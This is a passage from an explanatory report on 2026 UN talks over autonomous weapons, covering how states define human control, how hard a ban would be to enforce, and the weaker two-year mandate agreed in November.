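Russia told the meeting after the September session that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions or bans. It agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. It also claimed that autonomous weapons have major advantages and can reduce the harm that the law of war tries to prevent.

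That claim could be true, since a drone that recognises a tank may hit fewer houses than an unguided rocket. The strike on Zaporizhzhia counts against the claim, but a single failure doesn't show whether an ordinary drone would have done better.

A more immediate problem with letting each state define human control is that a state's definition may require very little when a weapon has no radio. According to McAuliffe, Ukrainian guidelines require a person to verify the target before the final attack, while Russia counts the ability to set a weapon's parameters or deactivate it as human control. Nobody can deactivate a drone in flight if it has no radio, so the Russian standard then requires only that somebody set the parameters. That would allow the patrol boat to fire at almost anything its owners had listed.

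The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and it sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement. Türkiye accepted the September text on the understanding that it creates no new legal standards and does not require constant direct control of a weapon.

Opponents could also argue that a treaty would be hard to enforce. Hindustan Times points out that a drone that finishes an operator's attack and a drone that picks its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in whether a person made the final choice, and investigators may be able to establish which kind was used only from wreckage after a strike. This is a serious problem for a ban that depends on the software, but less serious for the ICRC's restriction to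 military objects, because a series of attacks on petrol stations would be visible without anyone inspecting the software. A state could still blame a single attack on a malfunction.

### The review conference in November

The convention's members met again from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the September text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, describes their aim as preventing or limiting the ability of machines to kill without human control or accountability. Such rules could allow or forbid a vehicle out of contact with its operators to shoot at a crewed craft under advance orders, depending on how drafters defined control. Shooting at a missile would be much easier to reconcile with the proposal.

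The seven countries did not succeed, and the talks ran through the night and ended on the morning of 21 November with a weaker mandate. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed tighter limits and that the United States did not support binding ones. Ukraine, which is testing autonomous weapons, was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one.

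The experts could use the two years to write separate provisions for missile defence and for vehicles that have lost contact. A binding protocol would still need consensus, so Russia or the United States could block it again in 2028. Supporters, who are in the majority, might instead negotiate outside the convention. According to the ICRC, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee in October. Russia has described discussion in other forums as counterproductive. A treaty without the two countries could influence what other states build and buy, but it would not apply to Russian drones or an American patrol boat.
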